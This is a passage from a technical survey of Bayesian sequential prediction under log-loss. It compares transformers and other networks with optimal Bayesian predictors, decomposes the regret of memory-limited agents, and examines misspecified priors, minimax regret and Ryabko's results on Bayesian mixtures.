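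Agarwal and colleagues' main measure is the difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the optimal one. They used it to compare the transformer with an LSTM, with Mamba (a newer kind of network with a running memory) and with a plain network with no special machinery for sequences. They acknowledge that matching entropies do not guarantee matching forecasts. After one head from the bag, for instance, a forecast of 0.375 has the same entropy as the optimal 0.625, yet it adds 0.128 nats of regret.

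| Network | Error in the pairing task (bits) | Error in the hidden-state task (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Plain network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

They conclude that some designs can do kinds of Bayesian updating that others cannot. The large gaps support this, but the ranking of Mamba above the transformer is less secure. Elsewhere in the paper, a transformer of almost the same size, set up specifically for the hidden-state task, has an error of only 0.000075 bits. That error rises to 0.029 bits when the sequences are two and a half times as long as in training. They see the smooth rise as evidence that the network learned a general method, but the error of an exact method would not grow almost 400-fold.

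Feder and Urbanke give the most detailed comparison so far, reporting the network's regret alongside the optimal predictor's. They call the optimal predictor "informed Bayes" because it is given the prior, but unlike the informed predictor in this report, it is not given the hidden quantity. One of their sources has 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values that change independently. The code linking symbols to pairs is different in every sequence, so the optimal predictor has to average over 259,459,200 possible codes. The table gives regret on a single forecast after 1,024 symbols, for two training runs of each network.

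| Predictor | Regret (bits) | Added to the optimal regret |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal predictor | 0.0378 | 0 |
| Eight-layer transformers | 0.0402 and 0.0397 | 0.0024 and 0.0019 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.1430 and 0.1335 | 0.105 and 0.096 |

The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the hidden pairs, so they seem to have made little use of those pairs. The eight-layer networks, which also had more training, closed about 98% of the gap.

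Another of their experiments measures how much a more informative prior reduces log-loss. They trained one network on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias. When both predicted the same tosses of coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total log-loss over 256 tosses was lower by 2.293 bits, with a standard error of 0.015. For the two corresponding Bayesian predictors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

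A network learns its prior from the tasks in its training data, so that prior can differ from the one its designers had in mind. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) varies the number of different linear relationships in the training data from 1 to 65,536 and recovers each network's implied prior from data the network generates. With few relationships, the network behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only those relationships. As the number grew, it behaved more like one whose prior covers new relationships of the same general kind. Either network could be close to optimal for its own training data, so a small distance from the optimum is informative only if we know which prior defines the optimum.

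Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the optimal predictor's loss does not prove that a network computes a posterior internally. Their sources had at most 64 symbols and their networks at most 26 million parameters, far fewer than the language models in everyday use have.

Nobody can compute $P^*_t$ for those models, but one test of Bayesian forecasting does not require it. When the order of the outcomes carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's present forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next outcome, weighted by their probabilities. After one head from the bag, the optimal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.625. Its next forecast will be 0.7 if the next toss is heads and 0.5 if it is tails, and 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625. Feder and Urbanke cite 2024 work by Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Christopher Holmes, who found that language models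 violate a condition of this kind. A violation shows that a model is not an exact Bayesian predictor for such data, but not how much log reward it loses as a result. Passing the test would not show that a model predicts well, since an agent that always forecasts 0.5 passes it.

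## Agents that cannot remember everything

The optimal predictor uses the whole history, which grows with every outcome. An agent with limited memory or computing time has to work from a summary, which Kumar and colleagues call the agent state, $U_t$. The agent forecasts the next outcome from $U_t$ alone, then computes $U_{t+1}$ from $U_t$ and that outcome. It can recover information that $U_{t+1}$ leaves out only if later outcomes reveal it again.

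For a coin from the bag, the optimal forecast depends only on the lead of heads over tails, so an agent that keeps only this lead as its state can predict as well as one that remembers every toss. But the lead can grow without limit, so an agent with a fixed amount of memory can't always store it. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about the average of past tosses, since the number of possible averages grows with the number of tosses.

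The best prediction available from the state is the probability of the next outcome given what the state contains:

$$\tilde{P}_t(y) = \mathbb{P}(Y_{t+1} = y \mid U_t).$$

Suppose the agent remembers only the latest toss, which was heads. The best it can do is give heads a probability of 0.625 on the next toss. Before the third toss, the optimal predictor would give heads a probability of 0.7 if both earlier tosses were heads and 0.5 if they differed. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it uses the weighted average of the two probabilities.

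### Two kinds of prediction error

An agent can fall short of the optimal predictor because its state lacks something useful or because it uses its state badly. To separate the two, we split the log ratio as we did for regret, this time with $\tilde{P}_t$ in the middle:

$$\ln \frac{P^*_t(Y_{t+1})}{P_t(Y_{t+1})} = \ln \frac{P^*_t(Y_{t+1})}{\tilde{P}_t(Y_{t+1})} + \ln \frac{\tilde{P}_t(Y_{t+1})}{P_t(Y_{t+1})}.$$

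With the history fixed, the next outcome has distribution $P^*_t$, so the first term on the right averages to $\mathrm{KL}(P^*_t\|\tilde{P}_t)$. With only the state fixed, the next outcome has distribution $\tilde{P}_t$, so the second term averages to $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{P}_t\|P_t)$. Averaging over histories gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(P^*_t\|P_t)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(P^*_t\|\tilde{P}_t)]}_{\text{informational error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{P}_t\|P_t)]}_{\text{inferential error}}.$$

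The proof assumes that the state contains no information about the next outcome that is not in the history. The agent's total regret against an informed benchmark is the sum of these two errors and the optimal predictor's own regret.

The informational error is also a mutual information. It is the expected log-loss of the best forecast from the state minus the expected log-loss of the best forecast from the history, which is $\mathrm{H}(Y_{t+1}|U_t) - \mathrm{H}(Y_{t+1}|H_t)$. Someone who has the history gains nothing from also seeing the state, so we can replace the second term with $\mathrm{H}(Y_{t+1}|U_t,H_t)$. The difference is then, by definition,

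$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(P^*_t\|\tilde{P}_t)] = \mathrm{I}(Y_{t+1}; H_t \mid U_t).$$

The informational error is the information about the next outcome that is in the history but not in the agent's state. On the third toss from the bag, an agent that keeps only the latest toss has an informational error of 0.020 nats.

Another agent remembers both tosses but overreacts when they match, giving the same side a probability of 0.806 instead of 0.7. When they differ, it correctly gives each side 0.5. Its informational error is zero and its inferential error is 0.020 nats. The two agents have the same expected score, but only the overreacting agent could improve by using a better rule for turning its state into a forecast. The agent that keeps only the latest toss already makes the best use of its state.

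A designer can look for inferential error by fitting a new forecasting rule to the agent's existing state. If the expected log-loss falls, the inferential error was at least as large as the drop. Informational error is harder to measure because the entropy of the source is usually unknown.

An agent with enough memory can still have a large informational error. Kumar and colleagues point out that large neural networks typically use only a fraction of their storage to retain information from data. In distillation, for example, a small network trained on a large network's outputs often predicts much better than the same network trained on the original data, which shows that the small network had room for a better predictor than ordinary training found.

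Compared with having no memory, an agent's state $U_t$ lowers the expected log-loss by $\mathrm{I}(Y_{t+1};U_t)$, which is at most the state's entropy. One bit of memory can therefore lower this loss by at most 0.693 nats per forecast. In the bag example, storing the latest toss takes one bit and lowers the loss by only 0.032 nats.

### Forgetting and failing to take in

Informational error can arise when the agent discards something it once held or when it never stores something it observed. Kumar and colleagues call these forgetting and implasticity. Writing $Y_{a:b}$ for the outcomes from step $a$ to step $b$, they show that the informational error equals

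$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{I}(Y_{t+1};U_{t-k-1}\mid U_{t-k},Y_{t-k:t})}_{\text{forgetting}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{I}(Y_{t+1};Y_{t-k}\mid U_{t-k},Y_{t-k+1:t})}_{\text{failure to take in}}\Big).$$

Each $k$ refers to the update $k$ steps before the present one. The forgetting term is the useful information that was in the state before that update but is in neither the updated state nor any outcome from that update onward. The other term is the useful information that was in the outcome that arrived at that update but is in neither the updated state nor any later outcome.

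To prove this, we first add all the agent's earlier states to the history, which changes nothing because they came from the history. We then use the chain rule to remove one update at a time, starting with the latest. Each update contributes an outcome and the state before it, which we separate by applying the chain rule again.

The bag gives a simple case of each. An agent that keeps only the latest toss stores the first toss, then discards it to make room for the second, while an agent that keeps only the first toss never stores the second. The order of tosses doesn't matter, so both agents have the same error on the third toss.

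| Agent | Forgetting | Failure to take in | Inferential error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the latest toss | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps only the first toss | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Keeps both and overreacts | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |

If someone sometimes swapped the coin for another, keeping the latest toss would be the better policy.

Forgetting in this sense means losing information that is relevant to the future. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with the usual test in continual learning research, a test of whether an agent can still do its old tasks. If an agent forgets a task that will never return, it does badly on that test but loses no reward.

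### Regret that never vanishes

An agent with limited memory can have persistent regret even when the process it predicts stays the same. In the earlier example, each bit in a sequence of zeros and ones flips, or differs from the one before, with an unknown probability. Suppose this probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and the agent remembers only the last bit. Its best forecast then gives a flip a probability of 0.3, the average of the two.

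Compared with a predictor that knows the flip probability, the agent loses KL(0.1‖0.3) = 0.116 nats per step when that probability is 0.1 and KL(0.5‖0.3) = 0.087 when it is 0.5. The average is 0.102, and it never falls because the agent's state after a million steps contains no more information about the flip probability than its state after one.

The optimal predictor's total regret in this problem cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the entropy of the unknown flip probability. The total regret of the agent that keeps only the last bit passes this limit on its seventh forecast of a flip. The two predictors do equally well on the first forecast, because neither has yet seen whether the bit flips. On the second, the optimal predictor's regret has fallen to 0.084 and the agent's informational error is 0.018. In the long run, the optimal predictor's regret approaches zero and the agent's informational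 error approaches 0.102. All of that error comes from forgetting, because the agent stores each new bit in full.

Kumar and colleagues describe a similar agent that earns a point for each correct guess, and say that storing the latest bit is the optimal use of one bit of memory. That isn't true in general. Suppose the flip probability $p$ could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally plausible. The next bit then matches the last one with an average probability of 1/2, so the last bit alone is useless for prediction. But bits two steps apart match if there were two flips or none, which has an average probability of

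$$\mathbb{E}[p^2 + (1-p)^2] = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

An agent with one bit of memory can't always hold the bit from two steps before the one it is predicting, because it would also have to store the bit in between. It can instead save a bit, use it for two forecasts and then save a new one. It guesses right half the time on the first forecast and two-thirds of the time on the second, for an average of 58%. An agent that always keeps the latest bit is right 50% of the time. The agent that saves every other bit also gets more log reward, with an average regret of 0.165 nats per step against someone who knows $p$, compared with 0.193 for the agent that keeps the latest bit.

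The same example shows why an agent deciding what to keep should look beyond the next forecast. Armstrong (2026), in *Task-Sufficient Contraction*, asks which situations a summary can treat as identical without raising the expected loss. Under log-loss, it can merge two situations only if they call for the same forecast. An agent that has to name only the likeliest outcome, and otherwise acts perfectly, can merge any situations that share that outcome, so it could ignore whether heads leads by one or two.

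Armstrong's analysis is explicitly static, and the flipping bit example shows this limitation. After a single bit, the right forecast for the next one is 0.5 whether that bit was 0 or 1. Discarding the bit therefore adds no log-loss to the next forecast, but it adds 0.057 nats to the one after that.

### The price of a clock

The alternating agent needs to know whether the current step is odd or even. Kumar and colleagues limit the entropy of the state at each step, and a clock adds no entropy because its reading at any given step is certain: at step 1,000 it always reads 1,000.

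Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz warn in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) that giving an agent a clock that doesn't count toward its memory can lead to absurd results. An agent with such a clock needs only three states to decide between two hypotheses with an error as small as we like. They therefore concentrate on agents whose rules do not change with time, so an agent must use its memory to keep track of time.

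In a four-state version for the bag, the agent remembers its current guess about the coin and whether every toss in the current block has been heads. The clock divides the tosses into 1,024 blocks of ten. If a whole block lands heads, the agent guesses that the coin is heads-heavy. A heads-heavy coin produces about 58 such blocks on average, while a tails-heavy one has about one chance in a thousand of producing any. The agent then does the same with blocks of tails. After both stages its guess is almost certainly right, and using more and longer blocks makes it more reliable.

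This method can make an agent's regret as small as we like with at most four states. But the clock has to count 20,480 tosses, which takes 15 bits if the agent must store the count itself.

Without a clock, the agent could count the lead of heads over tails, up to a fixed limit in either direction. The table gives the agent's long-run regret against someone who knows the coin's bias, assuming the agent makes the best forecast from each count.

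| Memory | Possible states | Long-run regret per toss |
|---|---|---|
| Latest toss only | 2 | 0.099 |
| Lead, up to 1 either way | 3 | 0.068 |
| Lead, up to 2 either way | 5 | 0.026 |
| Lead, up to 5 either way | 11 | 0.001 |

The regret never reaches zero, because runs of misleading tosses keep pulling the counter toward the wrong side. But less than four bits of memory is enough to make it very small.

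Making 10,000 bad forecasts at the start does not lower an agent's long-run average reward. Kumar and colleagues argue that limited memory helps to rule out such slow learners. The slow agent needs at least 10,000 states to time its delay, and it can never use them again. If more memory always improves performance, a designer could raise the agent's long-run reward by putting those states to better use. The argument works if we limit the number of states, but not if we limit entropy, because the clock that times the delay then uses no capacity.

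Limited memory can also make it worthwhile to keep relearning patterns that never change. Kumar and colleagues imagine an agent that forecasts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. An agent with enough memory can stop learning once it knows both patterns. A smaller agent that can hold only one has to relearn the current pattern each time the season changes.

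### Tracking a drifting quantity

Kumar and colleagues use a tracking problem to show the trade-off between forgetting old information and failing to take in new information. A hidden quantity θ drifts over time. At each step it is multiplied by a number η slightly below one, then changed by a random amount that keeps its long-run variance at 1. The closer η is to one, the slower θ drifts. The agent observes θ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and must forecast its next observation.

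The agent's state is a single number. After each observation, it moves the state a fraction α of the way toward the new value:

$$U_{t+1} = U_t + \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - U_t) + Q_{t+1}.$$

The fraction α is the step size, and $Q_{t+1}$ is the rounding error of an agent that cannot store a number exactly. To simplify the mathematics, Kumar and colleagues treat this error as independent random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. They set the size of the noise so that the state contains exactly 2 nats of information about the history.

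Without rounding, the agent would forget nothing at any step size below one, because it could work out its previous state from its new state and the latest observation. With rounding, a larger step size causes more forgetting, because new observations displace more of what the state held. With a smaller step size, the agent takes in less from each observation. Both trends reverse slightly when the step size α is close to 1.

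The best step size balances the two errors. Kumar and colleagues derive an equation for it, which in terms of $r = 1 - \alpha$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$r + \frac{1}{r} = \eta + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\eta} - \eta\right).$$

The table gives the solutions for their three drift rates, along with the informational error that remains at the best step size, calculated from their formulas.

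| η | Best step size | Informational error with 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.012 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

When θ drifts slowly, old observations stay relevant for longer, so a smaller step size is better. Limiting memory also increases log-loss more, because more of the history is useful for prediction.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the best step size is the same for every memory capacity, including an unlimited one. With η = 0.9, halving the capacity from 2 nats to 1 raises the informational error from 0.012 to 0.079, but the best step size is still 0.59. At this step size, the state of an agent without rounding error contains all the information in the history about the next observation. An agent with limited memory can do no better than store an imprecise copy of that state.

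The result depends on adjusting the noise for each step size so that the state always holds the same amount of information. If the noise is instead the same for every step size, the best step size is larger when there is more noise, because a larger step size makes old rounding errors fade faster. An agent that always rounds to the nearest tenth is closer to this second case, so the best step size for an unlimited agent may not suit it.

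Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, study a similar problem without assuming that the agent updates its state in this way. They score estimates of θ by squared error and look for the best agent of any kind whose state holds at most $B$ nats about the history. For a single quantity, they prove that a simple agent is optimal. Its new state is a weighted sum of its old state and the latest observation, plus random noise. In the long run its expected squared error is

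$$M + e^{-2B}(\Sigma - M),$$

where $M$ is the error of an agent with unlimited memory and $\Sigma$ is the error of an agent with none. Each extra nat of memory cuts the avoidable error by a factor of about 7.4. With η = 0.9 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the error is 1 with no memory, 0.152 with 2 nats and 0.136 with unlimited memory.

Wen and colleagues also work out how to divide memory among several independent quantities. The agent should give each additional bit of memory to wherever the most avoidable error remains. In one of their examples, an agent tracks three groups of 100 quantities that differ only in drift rate, with η equal to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9. By their formula, the agent should give all its memory to the slowest group until it has about 0.82 nats for each quantity in that group. It should then start tracking the middle group too, and add the fastest group once it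 has about 1.18 nats for each of the slowest quantities. An agent with little memory therefore does best to ignore some quantities entirely, even though it could learn something about them.

### When the missing information matters most

*Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* also examines how quickly regret falls as a predictor keeps more of a signal. The signal has many independent components of decreasing importance, and the outcome is more likely to be "yes" when their combined value is high. A predictor with limited capacity keeps only the $p$ most important components.

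Suppose the size of the components falls in proportion to 1/*j*, where *j* is a component's rank, and the agent keeps *p* of them. If outcomes are noisy even for someone who sees the whole signal, regret falls like 1/*p*, so doubling *p* halves the regret. If the signal fully determines the outcome, regret falls only like $1/\sqrt{p}$, so halving it takes four times as many components. The same memory limit can therefore cause much more regret when the outcome is, in principle, perfectly predictable.

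The paper also separates the regret from missing information, which corresponds to informational error, from the extra regret of using a restricted forecasting rule, which corresponds to inferential error. Its restricted rule is a simple formula that turns the retained signal into a probability. When outcomes are noisy enough to blur the effect of the missing part, this formula does almost as well as any rule could, so nearly all the regret is informational. As outcomes become closer to certain, the formula can add substantial regret. The missing part then affects the total regret almost entirely through its variance, but the shape of its distribution can also affect how that total splits between the two errors. Two agents that use this formula and have the same total regret could therefore differ in how much a better forecasting rule would help them.

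## When the predictor's prior is wrong

The optimal predictor is optimal only under a stated prior. An agent could remember every toss, apply Bayes' rule without error and still forecast badly because it started from the wrong prior. If that prior gave the truth too little weight, the agent loses a fixed amount and then recovers, but if it excluded the truth, the agent may keep losing indefinitely.

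### Too little weight on the truth

Suppose an agent believes that only 1% of the coins in the bag are heads-heavy, but the coin being flipped is in fact one of them. We can compare this agent with a forecaster who knows the coin and always gives heads a probability of 0.75. The gap between their total rewards depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

| Lead of heads | Agent's next forecast of heads | Total shortfall so far |
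|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.255 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 3.81 |
| 6 | 0.690 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 0.749 | 4.60 |

The shortfall never exceeds ln 100, or 4.605 nats. To see why, write $P_k$ for the probability that hypothesis $k$ gives to a whole sequence, and $w_k$ for its prior weight. The agent's own probability for the sequence is the weighted average of these, which makes it a Bayesian mixture. For any hypothesis $j$,

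$$P(Y_1,\ldots,Y_T) = \sum_k w_k P_k(Y_1,\ldots,Y_T) \;\ge\; w_j P_j(Y_1,\ldots,Y_T).$$

The inequality holds because, as *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* puts it, a sum is larger than each of its terms. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln P(Y_1,\ldots,Y_T) \;\le\; -\ln P_j(Y_1,\ldots,Y_T) + \ln\frac{1}{w_j}.$$

The mixture's total log-loss is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_j)$ higher than that of hypothesis $j$. With $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, it is at most $\ln N$ higher than that of the best hypothesis. *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2001) credits this result to a 1988 paper by De Santis, Markowski and Wegman.

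The proof holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen toss by toss by an opponent who knows the agent's method. In betting terms, the agent divides its money among several managers and leaves it with them. If it gives 1% to one manager, it always has at least 1% of what it would have had by giving that manager everything.

The regret is a total over all the tosses, so the average per toss becomes negligible over a long run. If the prior gives the true bias a weight of one in a million, the regret is at most 13.8 nats, whether there are a hundred tosses or a billion. A weight of zero puts no such limit on the regret. If the prior spreads over every bias between 0 and 1, each exact bias has a weight of zero, and the regret instead grows slowly, reaching about ½ ln *T* after *T* tosses.

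### The average cost of a wrong prior

The mixture bound compares the agent with a single hypothesis. We can also ask what the wrong prior costs on average over the coins that are really in the bag. Let $P^*$ be the correct mixture's distribution over whole sequences, and let $Q$ be the distribution that the agent uses instead. As before, the agent's regret against someone who knows the coin is the optimal predictor's regret plus a divergence. For whole sequences, a lemma in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* writes this as

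$$T \times \text{Regret}_T = \mathrm{I}(\chi; Y_1,\ldots,Y_T) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*\|Q).$$

The divergence is the extra cost of using $Q$.

If the bag really holds equal numbers of each coin, the agent with the 1% prior has an expected regret of 0.230 + 0.298 = 0.528 nats over two tosses. The extra cost grows with more tosses, but it can never exceed the divergence between the two priors over coins, which is

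$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} = 1.614.$$

The reason is that both priors give the tosses the same probabilities once the coin is known. The divergence between their joint distributions over the coin and the tosses is therefore exactly 1.614, and the divergence for the tosses alone cannot be larger. Jeon and Van Roy divide the same term by *T* to bound the extra regret per step. For a normal prior with the right standard deviation but a mean three standard deviations off, the term is 4.5 nats.

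The divergence is finite only if the agent gives some weight to everything that could be true. Without that condition, Jeon and Van Roy's bound includes another error term, which often does not shrink as data accumulate.

### A fair coin that the agent never considered

Now suppose the agent allows only the two biases in the bag, 0.25 and 0.75, with equal prior weights, but someone has slipped in a fair coin. Both hypotheses are equally wrong and the tosses favor neither, so we might expect the agent to stay undecided and keep forecasting 0.5, the correct probability.

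The agent becomes confident in one of the two wrong hypotheses. Its posterior still depends only on how far one side leads the other, and with a fair coin the typical size of this lead grows like the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses, the lead has a 76% chance of being at least four, which makes the agent over 98% sure of one hypothesis. The hypothesis it favors changes whenever the lead crosses zero, which happens about 39 times, on average, in 10,000 tosses.

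While the agent is confident, it forecasts close to 0.75 or 0.25. Either forecast adds KL(0.5‖0.75) = 0.144 nats per toss to the expected log-loss of the best forecast, a constant 0.5.

| Tosses of a fair coin | Average regret per toss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.106 |
| 1,000 | 0.131 |
| 10,000 | 0.140 |
| Long-run limit | 0.144 |

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes the same problem with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. It also considers coins for which one hypothesis is closer to the truth. In our version, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is closer to 0.75, and the posterior settles there slowly. After 50 tosses, tails is still ahead 6% of the time, compared with about 0.004% for a true 0.75 coin. Even after the posterior settles, the agent loses 0.054 nats per toss relative to a predictor that knows the coin's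 bias.

The early rows of the table are low because the agent is still undecided, and its forecast of 0.5, the average of 0.25 and 0.75, does better than either hypothesis. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) makes the general point that, for losses such as KL divergence, the averaged forecast does no worse than the hypotheses do on average. So if all the hypotheses are wrong, staying uncertain between them can help.

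When the hypotheses are wrong, good log-loss does not guarantee good performance on another measure. Grünwald and van Ommen found an example in regression, where the task is to predict a number from other numbers. About half of their data points lay exactly on the true curve and the rest were scattered around it, but every hypothesis assumed the same scatter everywhere. For roughly the first 100 points, the Bayesian mixture had a lower log-loss than the best single hypothesis, because it combined hypotheses into a distribution unlike any one of them. But its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis.

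### The best hypothesis in hindsight

The mixture bound still holds for the fair coin, although both of the agent's hypotheses predict it badly. Over any number of tosses, the agent's total log-loss is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, more than that of whichever hypothesis fits better.

The benchmark here is the best hypothesis in hindsight, which, unlike the informed predictor, depends on the outcomes. Regret against it is

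$$\ln \frac{\max_k P_k(Y_1,\ldots,Y_T)}{P(Y_1,\ldots,Y_T)}.$$

The minimax regret is the smallest value that an agent can guarantee on every sequence. In 1987, Yuri Shtarkov found the predictor that achieves it, now called the normalized maximum likelihood predictor. It gives each sequence the probability that its best-fitting hypothesis gives it, then rescales these numbers so that they sum to one:

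$$P_{\text{NML}}(y) = \frac{\max_k P_k(y)}{\sum_{x} \max_k P_k(x)}.$$

Here $y$ is the sequence that occurs, and $x$ runs over all sequences of the same length. The regret is the logarithm of the denominator for every $y$. No other predictor can guarantee less. Any other predictor's probabilities also sum to one, so it must give some sequence less probability than this predictor does, and its regret on that sequence is higher.

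For two tosses and the two coins in the bag, the figures are as follows.

| Two tosses | Best coin's probability | Mixture's regret | NML predictor's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 0.5625 | 0.588 | 0.405 |
| Different | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.405 |

The normalized maximum likelihood predictor has lower worst-case regret than the mixture. But if the coin does come from the bag, the mixture's hindsight regret averages 0.367, compared with 0.405 for the normalized maximum likelihood predictor.

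The mixture is also easier to use. Its forecasts do not depend on how many tosses are to come, whereas the other predictor requires the total number to be set in advance. After one head, the other predictor gives heads a probability of 0.75 if there are two tosses in all, but 0.667 if there are three. It also requires a sum over every possible sequence.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the mixture can be far from minimax even with two hypotheses. In their example, one hypothesis always assigns probability 0.5 and the other always assigns $0.5 + 1/(2T)$. The ratio between the mixture's worst-case regret and the minimax regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Over 100 tosses, the mixture's worst-case regret is about 0.38 and the minimax regret is about 0.04. The ratio is large, but the absolute difference is small, and the mixture's total regret can never exceed 0.693.

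### Hindsight compared with knowing the truth

If the true hypothesis is in the set, the hypothesis that fits best in hindsight has at least as high a total reward, and it usually gains a little by fitting the noise. This makes it a harder benchmark than the truth. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) shows how much harder for outcomes that follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown center in *d* dimensions. In the long run, the minimax regret against the best hypothesis in hindsight is *d*/2 nats larger than the minimax expected regret against the truth.

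The choice can matter more for a single forecast. Fogel and Feder consider predicting each outcome in a fixed list from all the others, with hindsight as the benchmark. The lowest worst-case regret is about $(m-1)/T$ for $m$ possible outcomes and a list of length $T$, which is twice the figure for outcomes that follow one of the hypotheses.

Feder and Polyanskiy mainly study a case between these two. The outcomes are independent draws from a distribution that need not be in the set, and the benchmark is the hypothesis that is best on average. For the bell-curve problem, they prove that the minimax regret is almost the same as when the true distribution is in the set. Neither the standard Bayesian predictors nor normalized maximum likelihood achieves this regret, so they had to build a predictor with extra protection against extreme outcomes.

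A Bayesian mixture has an advantage here over forecasting with the hypothesis that has fit best so far. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* (Grünwald and de Rooij, 2005) studies both methods for models with one parameter. Under fairly general conditions, the mixture's regret against the best hypothesis grows like ½ ln *T*, even if the truth is outside the model. The other method's regret grows at that rate multiplied by the true variance of the outcomes divided by their variance under the best hypothesis.

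Suppose the model is the Poisson distribution, a standard model of counts in which the variance equals the mean. If the real counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12, the factor is 12/4, or three. After 1,000 counts, the leading term is 10.4 nats instead of 3.5. If every count is exactly 4, the factor is zero, and forecasting with one hypothesis does better than the mixture.

### Worst-case regret and mutual information

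The average regret of the optimal predictor is a mutual information, and this depends on a prior. A cautious forecaster might prefer a guarantee for every coin in the set. The redundancy-capacity theorem says how good that guarantee can be:

$$\min_Q \max_\theta \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\|Q) = \max_{\text{prior}} \mathrm{I}(\theta; Y_1,\ldots,Y_T).$$

The lowest worst-case expected regret against someone who knows θ equals the mutual information under whichever prior makes it largest. Communication engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Feder and Polyanskiy trace the theorem to work from 1974 to 1980.

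The proof that Jeon and Van Roy give has three steps:

1. The worst case over θ equals the worst average over priors, because a prior can put all its weight on the worst θ.
2. A minimax theorem allows us to swap the order, so that the prior is chosen first and the predictor second.
3. For any given prior, the best predictor is the Bayesian mixture, and its expected regret is the mutual information.

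By symmetry, equal weights are the worst prior for the two coins in the bag. The lowest regret that any predictor can guarantee over two tosses is therefore 0.230 nats, and the ordinary Bayesian predictor achieves it for both coins.

If the coin could have any bias, the worst prior for a single toss puts half its weight on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed one. The mutual information is then 0.693, compared with 0.193 when all biases are equally plausible. A predictor doesn't have to believe this prior to use its forecast of 0.5, which has an expected regret of at most 0.693 whatever the coin's bias.

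The guarantee does not rely on the agent's own probabilities, so it partly answers the own-lights objection to Bayesian forecasting. But it does depend on the list of hypotheses, and it does not cover a coin that is missing from that list.

### Ryabko's results

These theorems don't settle whether a Bayesian mixture is good enough for every set of hypotheses, including those with no convenient structure. The mathematician Daniil Ryabko has answered this for outcomes with finitely many possible values, and the answer depends on whether the truth is in the set.

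When the true model belongs to a given set, some prior over that set is always nearly optimal. Ryabko (2016) proves in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* that for any set of models and any predictor, some mixture of countably many models from the set does at least as well in the long run, whichever model is true. For example, the set could contain every process in which someone swaps a coin at unknown times for another of arbitrary bias. If the swaps are frequent, no predictor's average regret goes to zero, but some mixture achieves the lowest worst-case average regret.

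A predictor can satisfy a long-run result and still make terrible forecasts for any finite length of time. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) proves that there is a prior for which the mixture's total expected loss after *T* outcomes exceeds the other predictor's by at most 8 ln *T* nats, plus smaller terms. For a million outcomes the main term is 111 nats, or about 0.0001 per outcome. For some sets the excess must grow without limit, though perhaps extremely slowly. The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable prior, and doing so in general remains an open problem.

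If the truth is outside the set, every prior over the set can fail. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, constructs an example with outcomes 0, 1 and 2:

- Take all the endless sequences of zeros and ones in which the share of ones approaches one third in the way typical of a biased coin.
- For each such sequence, include one hypothesis. As long as the outcomes follow its sequence, it gives 1 a probability of one third and 0 a probability of two thirds. After any departure, it predicts 2 forever.
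- Let the actual outcomes be one of these sequences.

The hypothesis built on the actual sequence has a log-loss of 0.637 nats per outcome, which is the entropy of the biased coin. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/3 to the outcome 1 has the same loss.

A mixture of the hypotheses does much worse. After *T* outcomes, only the hypotheses whose sequences begin with those outcomes still count. Each of them gave the outcomes the same low probability as the simple predictor did. The mixture multiplies that probability by the prior weight of these hypotheses, which also shrinks, because a prior cannot give substantial weight to every possible beginning. On average over the sequences, this second factor adds at least 0.637 nats per outcome to the loss. The total is at least 1.273, worse than the 1.099 from giving all three outcomes equal probabilities.

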